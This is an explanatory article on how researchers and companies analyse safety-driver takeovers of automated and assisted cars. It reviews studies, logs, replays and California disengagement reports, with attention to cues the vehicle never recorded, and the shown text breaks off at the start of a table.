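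Schwager measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. The classifier scored 77.7% on the 29 reasons. It scored 92.1% when it only had to separate interventions that were useful for adjusting the speed-control function from those that were not. A rule that counted every press of the accelerator as useful and every use of the brake as useless scored 75.1% on this second task, which makes the 92.1% less impressive.

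Schwager replaced the signals one at a time with random values to find out which mattered. Randomizing the distance to the nearest roundabout lowered the classifier's score on the 29 reasons by 26 percentage points, and randomizing the distance to the nearest turn lowered it by 21. Randomizing the accelerator signal lowered it by only 1.4 points, probably because other signals carry the same information. The classifier depends heavily on where the car was and seems to assign the usual reason for that kind of place. This works for ordinary interventions, but it would probably classify a driver who stopped at a roundabout for a siren as giving way.

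The classifier's mistakes show what the log lacked. When drivers braked to take a turn more slowly, it attributed 34% of the cases to traffic at the turn. Schwager considers these two causes virtually impossible to tell apart without information about the surrounding traffic. When the car had failed to detect a vehicle ahead and the driver braked, the classifier was right in 47% of cases and attributed 23% to a red light. It recognised none of the 14 cases in which a driver accelerated to get through a green light.

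Schwager proposes adding radar, lidar and camera data, which should help with all these cases, but not with takeovers prompted by something the driver heard or remembered. The classifier also has no category for accidental or unexplained interventions, because Schwager removed them before training. It has a catch-all category for uncommon reasons, but assigned it correctly in only one of 24 cases. An analyst using such software on a large fleet would get a plausible reason for nearly every takeover, including those whose real cause was absent from the data.

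*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 739 takeovers by 16 American drivers using Level 2 assistance, either Cadillac's Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot. The study had no statements from the drivers and grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterwards. Some groups showed hard braking, strong acceleration or sharp steering. But 467 of the takeovers, or 63%, involved little change in speed or direction, so the car's motion revealed almost nothing about why the driver took over.

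Yang and colleagues searched the minute of driving after each of these gentle takeovers for highway exits, and found that the car left the main road in about 40% of cases. Among the Cadillac drivers, the exit came on average 30 seconds after a gentle takeover and 15 seconds after one with hard braking. No sensor could have detected the driver's plan to exit at the moment of the takeover, but a longer recording makes it easy to guess. An exit within a minute does not prove that the driver took over in order to exit, and some drivers would have taken over on that stretch anyway.

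### What video adds

Video shows reviewers the street and, if a camera faces the driver, where the driver was looking. In a study that Schwager summarises, Gershon and colleagues (2021) followed 14 Super Cruise drivers for a month each, in cars with cameras facing both inwards and outwards. Drivers started 84% of the 2,610 transfers of control, and the system started the rest. Two trained annotators classified 399 cases in which the driver went straight from hands-free driving to fully manual control.

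The annotators judged 31.6% of the takeovers to be strategic, meaning that the driver was following a longer-term plan, and 11.8% to be part of a manoeuvre. They classed another 56.4% as control transfers, in which the driver briefly reacted to something in the surroundings. The figure for manoeuvres is too low for takeovers in general, because the annotators left out cases where drivers switched off only part of the automation, as many did when overtaking or merging.

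Distinguishing planned from unplanned transfers helps a reviewer look for unrecorded cues. A planned transfer has a cause that existed before the recorded scene, but later driving often reveals it. An unplanned transfer has a cause in the scene itself, which the reviewer may be unable to find. Gershon and colleagues had no statements from the drivers, so even when they classified a transfer as a quick reaction, they might not have known what the driver had reacted to.

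Some drivers explain on camera why they took over. Song and Shangguan (2024), in *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, studied 50 clips by 24 YouTubers who were testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that its owner has to supervise. They used conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe speech, gestures and timing in detail and examine how each action responds to the one before. They describe four situations in which drivers took over: the car came too close to the vehicle ahead, drove at an unsuitable speed, chose the wrong lane or failed to give way to a pedestrian.

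In one clip, a driver in San Francisco was talking about the price of cars and turned the steering wheel in the middle of the word "software". The driver finished the sentence before explaining the takeover as "feeling a little bit too close to that car there". Because the explanation came after the action, it may be partly a reconstruction, though it fits what the video shows. The car may well have measured the same gap and treated it as acceptable. In that case, the data included the cue but not how much space this driver wanted.

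Video can also capture preparation that does not register in the pedal or steering signals. Another driver twice announced "covering the brake", with a foot ready over the pedal, before the car turned into the oncoming lane. Others kept their hands just above the wheel. Because the signals would not change until the takeover, an analyst relying on them alone might conclude that the driver had reacted within a fraction of a second.

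Song and Shangguan do not estimate how common each situation is, and their clips could not support an estimate. People who film themselves choose what to publish, and some were attempting a "zero takeovers" challenge, which gave them a reason to avoid taking over. Still, a video with sound and a view of the driver preserves more of the possible cues than any of the logs described so far.

### A safety driver watching a remote driver

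The German company Vay operates cars by remote control. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 183 occasions on which a safety driver in the car overrode a remote driver during training in Las Vegas. The remote driver had less information than the safety driver, because they watched the street on three screens, with a delay, and felt less of the car's movement. Microphones outside the car sent traffic noise to the remote driver's headphones, so the remote driver may have been able to hear a siren.

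The researchers classified the interventions afterwards from video. In 38%, the remote driver had not reacted in time to other road users or obstacles. In 22%, the car was leaving its lane, and in 19% the remote driver had braked too late for a sign or traffic light. Vay required remote drivers to announce their intentions and any changes around the car, so the researchers could tell whether a driver had missed something or had noticed it but not responded well enough. Remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the late-braking interventions. In 25 of those, they had called out the sign or light but did not brake well enough.

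Hans and Adamy suggest that the delay, the limited physical feedback or a distorted sense of space may explain why remote drivers left their lane in slow turns, but they did not test these explanations. Interventions became much rarer over the first 400 km of experience, although the remote drivers still drove using screens. They may have learned to compensate for the limited physical feedback. Weaker drivers may also have dropped out, since all 25 drivers contributed data at the lowest level of experience and only 16 at the highest.

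The way Hans and Adamy selected their cases limits what the cases can show about unrecorded cues. They kept only interventions for which the remote driver was to blame, and excluded those caused by technical faults or other people's misbehaviour. If a safety driver took over because of something the remote driver could not have known about, the case would probably not be among the 183. Hans and Adamy also could not determine whether the precautionary takeovers had been necessary.

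### What drivers say later

Interviews can reveal reasons for a takeover that have nothing to do with the scene around the car and that video might not show. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 Americans who drove with Level 2 assistance. One disliked the routes the navigation system chose and sometimes preferred to drive through the woods or past attractive houses. Others wanted manual control because they felt legally or morally responsible for what the car did.

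However, the interviewers asked about habits, such as when participants preferred to drive manually, so the answers cannot be matched to particular takeovers. The reasons participants remembered may also be rare ones. Yang and colleagues cite earlier interviews with Tesla drivers in which some disengagements seemed random and the drivers did not know why they had disengaged.

A driver may also have acted on a mistaken belief about the car. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners about how they explained their cars' behaviour. One had concluded that the car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a traffic cone. Another believed that the system needed enough activity around it and could fail on North Dakota's empty roads. The owners used such theories to decide when to trust the automation, but could not check them. If the first owner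 took over to avoid a cardboard box, an interview would reveal the belief behind the takeover, but only the car's own data could show whether it had detected the box.

### The driver's threshold

Two drivers can notice the same thing and interpret it the same way but act differently, because one needs more evidence of danger before taking over. This threshold is also a cause of takeovers, and it goes unrecorded. Chu and colleagues' interviews with 26 Chinese safety drivers are the best evidence of how it varies, because some of the drivers' employers wanted early takeovers and others wanted late ones.

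The rule given earlier for precautionary braking also shows how an employer's policy can affect takeovers. The risk threshold for taking over is *L* / *H*, where *L* is the loss from taking over and *H* is the harm that a takeover would prevent. If *H* is 50 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 2%. An employer that wants to see the car's mistakes treats an early takeover as a loss of test data, which might raise *L* to 5 and the threshold to 10%. A driver who puts the risk at 5% would take over under the 2% threshold but wait under the 10% threshold, even if the two logs were identical up to that moment.

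Fear of blame adds to *H*, which moves the threshold the other way. Accident rates counted heavily in the drivers' performance reviews, and eight of the 26 told Chu and colleagues that their company would punish or even dismiss them over an accident. Personal inclination also matters. One driver occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing this was against the rules.

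The drivers said they mostly followed company policy when risk was low and acted on instinct when it was high. Policy should therefore have the most effect on precautionary takeovers, which are already the hardest to explain from the log.

In risky situations, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control themselves even if the car's decision might be correct. One said they would still prefer this even after the car had turned out to be right in many disagreements. A takeover by such a driver is weak evidence that the car was about to make a mistake. It may not even show that the driver expected one, since some said they simply felt safer holding the wheel.

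These are general statements about how people drive, and the researchers did not compare them with takeover logs. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the drivers may have been reluctant to admit to lapses at work. The interviews are good evidence that thresholds differ, but they provide no estimate of how many takeovers this explains.

The Porsche data show signs of similar differences among people using driver assistance. Six of the 17 drivers accounted for more than 80% of the interventions to delay slowing down for a lower speed limit, while two never set the car's speed above the limit. Schwager and colleagues caution that the participants had different commutes, so the roads may explain part of the variation. Companies testing self-driving cars can avoid this problem by comparing drivers on the same route. Storing the instructions in force, the software version and a code for the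 driver with every takeover would also help, and requires no new sensor.

### How common unrecorded cues are

No published study appears to have measured what share of takeovers drivers made because of a cue the vehicle did not record. The available counts measure other things. The figure of 21 safety drivers who preferred their own judgement counts people rather than takeovers. The classifier's errors are due to rare categories as well as missing information. California's reports specify who started each disengagement, but a driver can start one for any reason.

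Schwager's recount allows some rough bounds for Porsche employees using Level 1 assistance. The first is for the log as recorded, without video. Schwager attributed 340 interventions to right-of-way situations, such as a car coming the other way in a narrow street, and 208 to traffic lights. Together these make up 16% of the total. The log included neither the colour of the lights nor any traffic except the vehicle ahead, so at least about that share of interventions had a cause outside the recorded data. A single front camera would have captured many of these causes.

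For sounds, glances and gestures, we can calculate an upper bound instead. No label covers them, but they could account for some or all of the 105 interventions without an explanation and the 32 that Schwager labelled only as "other" or "other traffic interactions", which together make 137 cases, or 4%. If every right-of-way intervention had also depended on a sound or a glance, the figure would rise to 14%. This assumes that the remaining labels are correct, for example that drivers who reported braking for a red light did so because of the light. The true share in this group was probably much lower than 14%. The share could easily be higher in a city centre, since about three quarters of the distance in the Porsche study was on highways, country roads and other roads outside towns.

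Memory and anticipation have no such upper bound. Every participant knew the route, and someone who slowed for a bend may have been responding to its shape or remembering a tractor that had pulled out there the week before. Gershon and colleagues' annotators classed 31.6% of transfers as strategic, which suggests that drivers using assistance on highways commonly act for reasons formed in advance. Many of those drivers were presumably planning to leave the highway, which would be clear from the next minute of driving.

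None of these figures carry over to safety drivers. Self-driving cars under test are meant to handle red lights and crossing traffic by themselves, which should remove many easily explained takeovers and leave a larger share of puzzling ones. But these cars have more sensors than the Porsches, and their logs often include video.

A company could directly measure the share of takeovers triggered by cues outside the sensors. Right after each takeover, it would ask the safety driver what they had seen, heard, remembered or expected. A second person would then search the log for the cause without seeing the driver's answer, and the company would count how often that search did not find what the driver had described. With 300 takeovers and a true share of 10%, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few drivers supplied most of the cases.

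## Reading a single takeover record

To find the cause of a takeover in a log, an analyst usually starts at the moment the automation switched off. The analyst then finds the driver's first input, watches the scene before it, checks what the driver did afterwards and chooses a reason code, which categorizes the cause. At any of these steps, the analyst can miss a cue that wasn't recorded, and will often attribute the takeover to something visible instead.

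ADAS-TO, the collection of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers that Wang and Zhou analysed, is a good guide because its rules are public. Its drivers were supervising driver assistance in production cars, but an invented case with a safety driver in a self-driving test car can show how such rules apply to a cue.

| Seconds from disengagement | On the street | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | The car, travelling at 40 km/h, starts to slow for a woman standing at a crossing without lights. | Braking by the automation, and a pedestrian at the kerb |
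| −2.4 to −1.6 | She waves the car on. | A moving arm on the video, and a pedestrian who stays in one place on the object list |
| −0.4 | The driver presses the accelerator at about 21 km/h. | The pedal signal |
| 0 | The automation switches off. | The time of disengagement |
| +1.3 | The car passes the crossing. | The woman, still at the kerb |

### The time of disengagement

Each ADAS-TO clip lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the dataset, explains that the assistance had to be on for at least one second before the disengagement and off for at least one second after it, and that the software ignored interruptions shorter than half a second. These rules exclude flickering signals, but also very short interventions. If the driver in the invented case had tapped the accelerator, there would be no clip if the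 automation had resumed almost at once, or if the car's accelerator overrode the automation without switching it off.

A ten-second clip is long enough to include the wave, but not every cause or consequence of a takeover. If a driver takes over because of a distant siren, the clip may end before the ambulance arrives. Yang, McKerral and colleagues found that takeovers with braking at normal highway speed often came before an exit, and the clip would not show an exit more than ten seconds after the disengagement. A longer clip would help in both cases, but if the driver took over because of a mistake the car made last week, no clip of practical length would show that mistake.

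### The first driver input

The driver must have noticed the cue before acting on it, so the driver's first input is a better place to start searching for the cue than the disengagement. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In the March version of the dataset, 61.7% of the clips had signals recorded every 0.1 seconds, so the order of the two events is often uncertain in those clips. Wang and Zhou caution that small differences depend on signal timing and processing, and that the order does not identify what started the takeover.

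Their measure of the first input covers the brake and the steering wheel but not the accelerator, because cars differ in how they respond to it. If the driver in the invented case touches the brake two seconds after the disengagement, for a bend beyond the crossing, the measure counts that as the driver's first action, and the automation seems to have switched off before the driver did anything. The accelerator signal is still in the file, but an analyst who relies on the calculated time would look for a fault in the system or a hazard at the bend.

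The earlier paper does count the accelerator. It labels each takeover by the first control the driver used between 0.2 seconds before the disengagement and 0.5 seconds after it. Braking came first in 39.6% of the clips, steering in 25.3%, the accelerator in 13.5%, and several controls at once in 7.9%. The paper labels the remaining 13.7% "System" because they had no pedal or steering input in that window. If a driver heard a siren and cancelled the assistance with a button, that label would wrongly attribute the driver's decision to the car.

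Wang and Zhou are more careful with the 308 disengagements in their main statistical analysis. In 54 of them, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before the disengagement, and another 12 had no recorded input from ten seconds before it to two seconds after. They use these groups to describe the signals, not to conclude who or what ended the assistance.

### The scene before

The analyst next watches the approach, which ADAS-TO records as front-view video at 20 frames a second and as signals describing the lane and the vehicle ahead. The wave would fill about 16 frames of the video. The signals don't include pedestrians, so an analysis based on them would show a car slowing on an empty road. An analyst relying on the signals would have to explain the takeover by the vehicle ahead, the only road user they describe.

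Wang and Zhou's main measure of the situation ahead is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap:

Λ = *c* / *s*

Here *c* is how much faster the car is travelling than the vehicle ahead, and *s* is the distance between them. Looming is zero when the gap is not closing. A car 40 metres behind another and gaining on it at 2 metres per second has a looming of 0.05 per second, so it would hit the other car in 20 seconds if neither changed speed.

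The researchers wanted to know whether drivers take over when the assistance lets looming grow more than a person would. To find out how people respond, they fitted a formula to 822 takeovers after which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Leaving out a short delay, the fitted braking is

3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × Λ

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. The formula gives stronger braking at higher speeds and shorter gaps. For each moment before a takeover, the researchers went back one second, simulated how a person would have driven from there, and compared the resulting looming with the actual figure. Any amount by which the actual looming was higher is **excess looming**.

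Suppose the car in the example is travelling at 20 metres per second. The formula gives braking of about 0.65 metres per second squared. If that took effect at once, looming would fall to 0.035 after one second. If the assistance did not brake, looming would rise to 0.053, so the excess would be about 0.018. Wang and Zhou estimate that each 0.01 of excess raises the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, so the odds here would be nearly 40% higher than with no excess.

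That association is clear, but using it improved prediction very little. The researchers tested their model on 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on another, 308 of which led to a disengagement within three seconds. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen moment just before a takeover higher than a randomly chosen moment with no takeover. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Adding excess looming raised it from 0.756 to 0.765, so the model ranked about nine more pairs correctly in every thousand.

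The remaining errors could have several causes besides things the drivers noticed and the car did not record. The model used only a few numbers about speed, the gap and signal quality. It did not use the video, so it could not take into account brake lights two cars ahead, although the clip may show them. Drivers also differ in how much risk they accept, and an otherwise good forecast can be wrong because a driver waits half a second longer than expected. Some of the errors may come from the form of the model or from noise in the radar signal. A more flexible model that received the recent speeds and gaps did about as well as the one with excess looming, which suggests that excess looming mostly summarized information already in the log.

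Accurate prediction would not rule out an unrecorded cue either. When traffic slows for a siren, looming rises for the cars behind, and a model could predict their drivers' takeovers without a recording of the siren. Testing for a missing cue requires recording it. A company could add microphones, train one model with the sound and another without it, and compare how well they predict the same takeovers.

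Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, came closer to such a test by giving models a much richer record. They collected video of the road and of the driver, vehicle signals, radar data and location features from volunteers using driver assistance, but do not list sound. The test data for their models came from 162 hours of driving with 1,800 handovers (the driver switching the assistance on) and 1,793 takeovers.

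The models received five seconds of data and predicted whether a handover or takeover would follow within three seconds. The researchers scored them by AUPRC, which rewards finding real events with few false alarms. Random guessing scores about the share of positive cases, which was 0.148 for handovers. A model using vehicle signals scored 0.236, and adding features from the two videos raised this to 0.335. The videos therefore contained useful information that was missing from the first model's inputs.

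A model given the driver's pedal and steering inputs scored 0.478 on takeovers, against 0.120 for guessing. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended the data at least one second before the driver's first action, the score fell to 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing, so the model had mostly been detecting takeovers already in progress. The researchers also tried recordings of up to 60 seconds and several other types of model, but none scored above 0.070.

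They conclude that the data probably lacks information about upcoming takeovers, since the same methods did well on other tasks. This is better evidence of a gap in the record than Wang and Zhou's modest AUROC, although the final test had only 92 takeovers. The result does not show what was missing, which may be the driver's plans or tolerance for risk rather than a sound or gesture. The information may also have been in the video but not in the features the models received. The software that computed those features read two frames a second, so the woman's wave would have appeared in only one or two frames.

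### The driver's response

Events after the disengagement can show whether the driver had a good reason to act. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) for 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on another vehicle when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement. An analyst who stops the video at the disengagement may therefore miss the most dangerous moment and judge the takeover unnecessary.

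The driver's later actions are less reliable evidence of motive. Wang and colleagues used them, together with the conditions beforehand, to separate planned takeovers from those forced by a risk or a system limit. Their software checked for signs of a deliberate manoeuvre, such as a turn signal followed by steering, and classed any takeover without such signs as forced. A driver who hears an ambulance behind may signal and pull over. The software would probably class this urgent response as planned, because the signal and steering look like a planned lane change.

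Four experts reviewed 500 of the clips, and the software's classification matched theirs in 84% of cases. But the experts, like the software, looked for a deliberate manoeuvre after the disengagement. The match therefore shows that both methods classify the same record similarly, though both could be wrong about what the driver intended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases are "inherently ambiguous without direct observations of driver intent".

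In the invented case, the driver responds by speeding up past a pedestrian who does not cross. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in drivers using Super Cruise, who took over and accelerated after the system had braked strongly in slow traffic. A reviewer who knows this pattern has an explanation for the takeover before considering the woman's arm.

### The reason code

The last step replaces the scene with a category. Wang and Zhou wanted to study braking and steering without the effects of turns and planned stops, so their categories describe the driving situation rather than the driver's reason for taking over. Software proposed a category for each clip, and people reviewed every clip kept for the main analysis.

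| Category | Clips | An unrecorded cue that could end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane or another vehicle | 6,329 | A driver brakes on a straight road because of a horn. |
| Turning | 4,192 | A driver turns off to avoid a street known to be blocked. |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar control | 3,090 | A driver stops at the line because of a siren, and the light then turns red. |
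| Changing lanes | 2,581 | A driver moves over for an ambulance behind. |
| Atypical | 254 | A police officer directs cars around an accident. |

The researchers kept 6,206 clips from the first category and excluded the rest. "Atypical" includes unusual scenes, faulty data and clips with too little evidence for a decision, and reviewers put uncertain cases there. Excluding these clips removed takeovers in which the scene was unclear, but it can leave in takeovers prompted by unrecorded cues. For example, if a driver brakes for a horn while following another car, the scene is clear, so the clip stays in and the analysis relates the braking to the vehicle ahead. If a cue leads to a turn or a lane change, the clip is excluded along with ordinary turns and lane changes.

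The exclusion therefore makes the remaining 6,206 clips look easier to explain than they are. For the same reason, the 254 atypical clips (1.5% of the total) cannot be used to estimate how often drivers act on unrecorded cues. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched 79.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement, so the reviewers achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.53).

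Some reason codes name a cause, and software can assign them. Wang and colleagues selected 285 takeovers with very short gaps or times to collision and used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to identify the hazards. For each takeover, the model received video frames from five, three and one seconds before the driver acted, along with the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It produced three answers and combined them in a fourth round. The researchers then sorted the cases into 223 involving traffic, 38 involving poor road markings or roadworks, and 24 involving conditions such as glare or rain.

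These add up to 285, so every takeover was assigned a visible cause, and there was no group for cases where the driver's reason could not be found. Repeating the question can reduce random errors, but it cannot supply information missing from all three frames. The researchers also report that useful visual warnings were present at least three seconds before the takeover in 59.3% of cases. The driver may have responded to the visible warning, or it may just be the most noticeable thing in a scene where the driver heard a horn.

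The same method would fail in the invented case. The driver acted 0.4 seconds before the disengagement, so the three frames would come from 5.4, 3.4 and 1.4 seconds before it. The woman waved between 2.4 and 1.6 seconds before the disengagement, so all three frames would show her standing at the kerb with her arm down.

Suppose a human reviewer at the company watches the clip at normal speed, concentrating on the car. The car slows for a pedestrian, she does not cross, and the driver accelerates past her. The reviewer enters the code "excessive caution". The code fits everything the reviewer noticed, but it treats the slowing as a mistake. The car was right to slow, since the woman could have crossed at any point until she waved, and she may have waved only because the car was slowing.

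A voice note like those Schwager and colleagues collected would have prevented the mistake. Without one, the reviewer could record the observation, "driver accelerated past a waiting pedestrian", separately from the inference, "the car was too cautious". Someone who later doubts the inference would still have the observation. The company could also allow the code "no cause found", so that reviewers don't force uncertain cases into the nearest category. The same caution applies to DRARL, a training method that automatically looks for the reason for a takeover.

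### Replaying the takeover

Companies can also check a takeover by simulating what would have happened if the driver had left the car alone. Google's self-driving car project, which became the separate company Waymo in December 2016, did this early on and described the method in that month's disengagement report to California. Waymo (2016) reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles, excluding many thousands that it considered routine. Engineers replayed the incidents in which a driver had taken control and predicted what the car and the people around it would have done otherwise. They could also create thousands of variations with different speeds, timings and angles. The replays and the driver's feedback helped them decide which incidents mattered for safety.

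*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes more fully how Waymo's replays worked by then. The simulation starts with the car's position and motion just before the disengagement. The driving software receives the recorded sensor data and controls a simulated car for a few seconds. At first, other road users move as they did in the recording. If the simulated car's path overlaps with another road user's, a model of human behaviour replaces that person's recorded movements and predicts whether they would have braked or swerved in time. If the two still collide, analysts estimate how severe the crash would have been.

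The researchers applied this method to test driving with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation. Most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, so this result does not mean that the drivers were wrong to take over. The behaviour models also produced a single response to each situation, whereas real people vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

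A replay sometimes reveals the danger behind an unrecorded cue. For example, a driver might hear a siren and brake at a green light. If the log runs until the ambulance crosses, the simulated car may drive into the ambulance's recorded path. Engineers then learn that the takeover prevented a collision, but not that the driver heard a siren. If the log ends sooner, the simulated car crosses an empty junction and the braking looks like a mistake.

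Schwall and colleagues describe a hypothetical case similar to that of the woman at the crossing. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver, judging that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. They use the case to explain why the simulation must model the vehicle behind. That vehicle did not slow in the recording, so it might hit the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked. The calculation does not consider how the safety driver could tell what the pedestrian intended.

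In a replay of the invented case, the simulated car keeps braking and stops at the crossing 3.4 seconds after the time of the disengagement. The woman stays at the kerb because she stayed there in the recording. There is no collision, and the car has stopped for someone who never crosses, so the result seems to confirm the code "excessive caution".

The engineers might then make the software less cautious and test the new version on the same recording. Waymo, for example, adds disengagements to a library of scenarios for testing later software. The new version drives past the crossing at 40 km/h and passes the test because the woman in the recording stands still whatever the car does. On the street, the next pedestrian may not have waved, and may step out expecting the car to slow.

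## Reading disengagement reports

Regulators and outside researchers rarely see a takeover log or a replay. For more than a decade, many relied on the lists of disengagements that every company testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to submit to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. Each disengagement had one line, often with no more than a sentence about the cause. California dropped the requirement in 2026, but the old lists and the studies based on them remain.

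### What the old rule required

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (2024 text), counted a deactivation of the automation as a disengagement if a failure in the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver, the regulation's term for a safety driver, to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". A similar clause covered cars without a driver.

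Under that wording, a company did not have to report it when a driver switched off the automation at the end of a shift. Precautionary takeovers were harder to classify. If a driver braked at a green light because of an ambulance siren, the company probably had to report it, since the car might otherwise have hit the ambulance. But if a driver took over outside a school before any child appeared, it would be hard to show afterwards that safe operation had required the takeover.

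The California DMV later described the rule much more broadly in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, writing that section 227.50 had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The definition contains no such words, and at least one large company had not read it that way, since Waymo left many thousands of disengagements it considered routine out of its 2016 report. The DMV may have been describing what some companies sent in. The two readings would produce very different counts from the same driving, so two companies' lists may not cover the same kinds of event.

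The annual report was due on 1 January and covered the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement, the company stated the type of road, whether the car could operate without a driver, whether a driver was present, and who had initiated the disengagement: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. The company also had to describe the facts that caused the disengagement in language a non-technical person could understand. It also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

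A company could have used the description to explain that its driver had heard a siren or remembered an earlier fault at that junction. But the rule did not specifically require companies to report what the driver had noticed, nor did it require the software version or the company's policy on takeovers. It had no fixed list of causes either. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that the detail companies provided varied substantially as a result.

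### What companies wrote

An Uber entry from 1 March 2018 gives the cause of a test driver's takeover on a street as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". The driver might have heard a siren, seen a pedestrian look the wrong way, remembered a fault or followed an instruction. Because of the "or", readers cannot tell whether the takeover was precautionary. The entry is a sample in Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*. Another sample, from Waymo in 2017, reads "Disengage for a software discrepancy", which attributes the disengagement to software without identifying the error.

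Longer entries can be just as inconclusive. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes one in which the safety driver disengaged "upon judging that vehicle was too close to road/lane boundary". The company listed the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue" and said that the weather was fine, the road was dry and no other factors were involved. The driver's judgement about distance is a useful clue, because the car should have measured the same distance. But the stated root cause could mean an undetected object, a misread lane line or anything else. If the driver had steered away from the kerb because somebody shouted, the company could have filed the same text, and outsiders would not have known about the shout.

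That entry looks like a template, and companies relied heavily on templates. Ward found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, or about one for every 21 reports. Khan and colleagues put the share of distinct descriptions in the 2022 and 2023 reports at 4%. A sentence written in advance is unlikely to mention a wave or a shout. Ward also cites Anderberg and Olsson, who tried to turn the reports into virtual tests and found that many contained too little information to reconstruct the situation.

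Many descriptions give the driver's action instead of the cause of the takeover. Ward counted 65 uses of "accelerator" and 36 of "brake" in the 312 descriptions, apparently in sentences about pressing a pedal to change speed. For the driver who accelerated after a woman at a crossing waved the car on, a sentence like that would include the acceleration but not the wave that prompted it.

### What researchers counted

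In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) analysed reports up to January 2017 for trends, the average distance driven before a failure, and contributing causes, and identified shortcomings in California's regulations. They described disengagements as "safety-critical failures". This fits only part of the rule's definition, because a takeover for a siren can be critical to safety even when nothing in the car has failed. Some companies at the time did not clearly distinguish disengagements started by the driver from those started by the system, so any estimate of the share started by drivers in those years is uncertain.

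In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents involving 144 cars, which had driven 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode. Their software assigned causes by matching keywords in the companies' descriptions, so it could not check whether a company had identified the cause correctly. They concluded that most disengagements came from the machine-learning parts of the system, through errors in perception, decisions or control. In a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, drivers had initiated about half of the disengagements.

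Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), whose study Khan and colleagues summarise, analysed 5,731 of 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. About 147,000 of the disengagements they excluded came from two companies, which Zhang and colleagues identify as Apple and Uber. Both companies recorded the cause of every driver-initiated disengagement as "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues also excluded planned tests, disengagements in parking facilities or outside the conditions the car was designed for, and entries whose cause or initiator they could not determine.

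These exclusions make sense in a study of stated causes, but they remove many of the takeovers that companies did not explain, which are likely to include those triggered by unrecorded cues. They also affect the share of disengagements that drivers initiated, which was 75% in the remaining entries. If drivers had initiated all 147,000 removed disengagements, including them would raise the share to 99%.

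*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021), a review and study of crash reports, gives the share of disengagements in the same study that were initiated by humans as 25%. Song and colleagues probably swapped the two groups, since Khan and colleagues report 75% and Zhang and colleagues also describe human-initiated disengagements as more likely. According to Song and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues attributed 35% of disengagements to planning, 26% to hardware or software, 21% to perception and 7% to control.

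Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid sorting descriptions by hand. They collected reports from 2014 to 2020, used text recognition on the scanned forms, and removed descriptions of fewer than five words and the repetitive Apple and Uber entries, which left 14,282 reports. Three student workers marked the words that stated causes and effects, and sorted the causes into nine categories. The researchers then trained a language model called ELECTRA to reproduce these labels. Its F1 score was 0.90 for finding causes and effects, and a version that also had to name the category scored 0.75. These scores measure how well the model matched the students' reading of the text. If a company blamed perception for a takeover that was actually prompted by a siren, the model could repeat that mistake and still be scored as correct.

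Ward grouped the 312 different descriptions for 2023 into eight clusters by recurring topic and counted the reports in each. One cluster, which Ward interpreted as departures from expected safe behaviour, contained 3,566 of the 6,584 reports. Within it, Ward attributed 1,926 disengagements to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Because companies reused their descriptions, a single template from a company that filed many reports can greatly affect these counts.

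Khan and colleagues sorted the causes in the 2022 and 2023 reports into six categories for the automated system and one for everything else. Among reports with a known cause, prediction accounted for about 24%, planning for 21%, perception for 17% and causes outside the system for 1%. They caution that the categories generally describe where the system fell short rather than the root cause.

| Study | Reports behind the driver's share | Initiated by drivers |
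|---|---|---|
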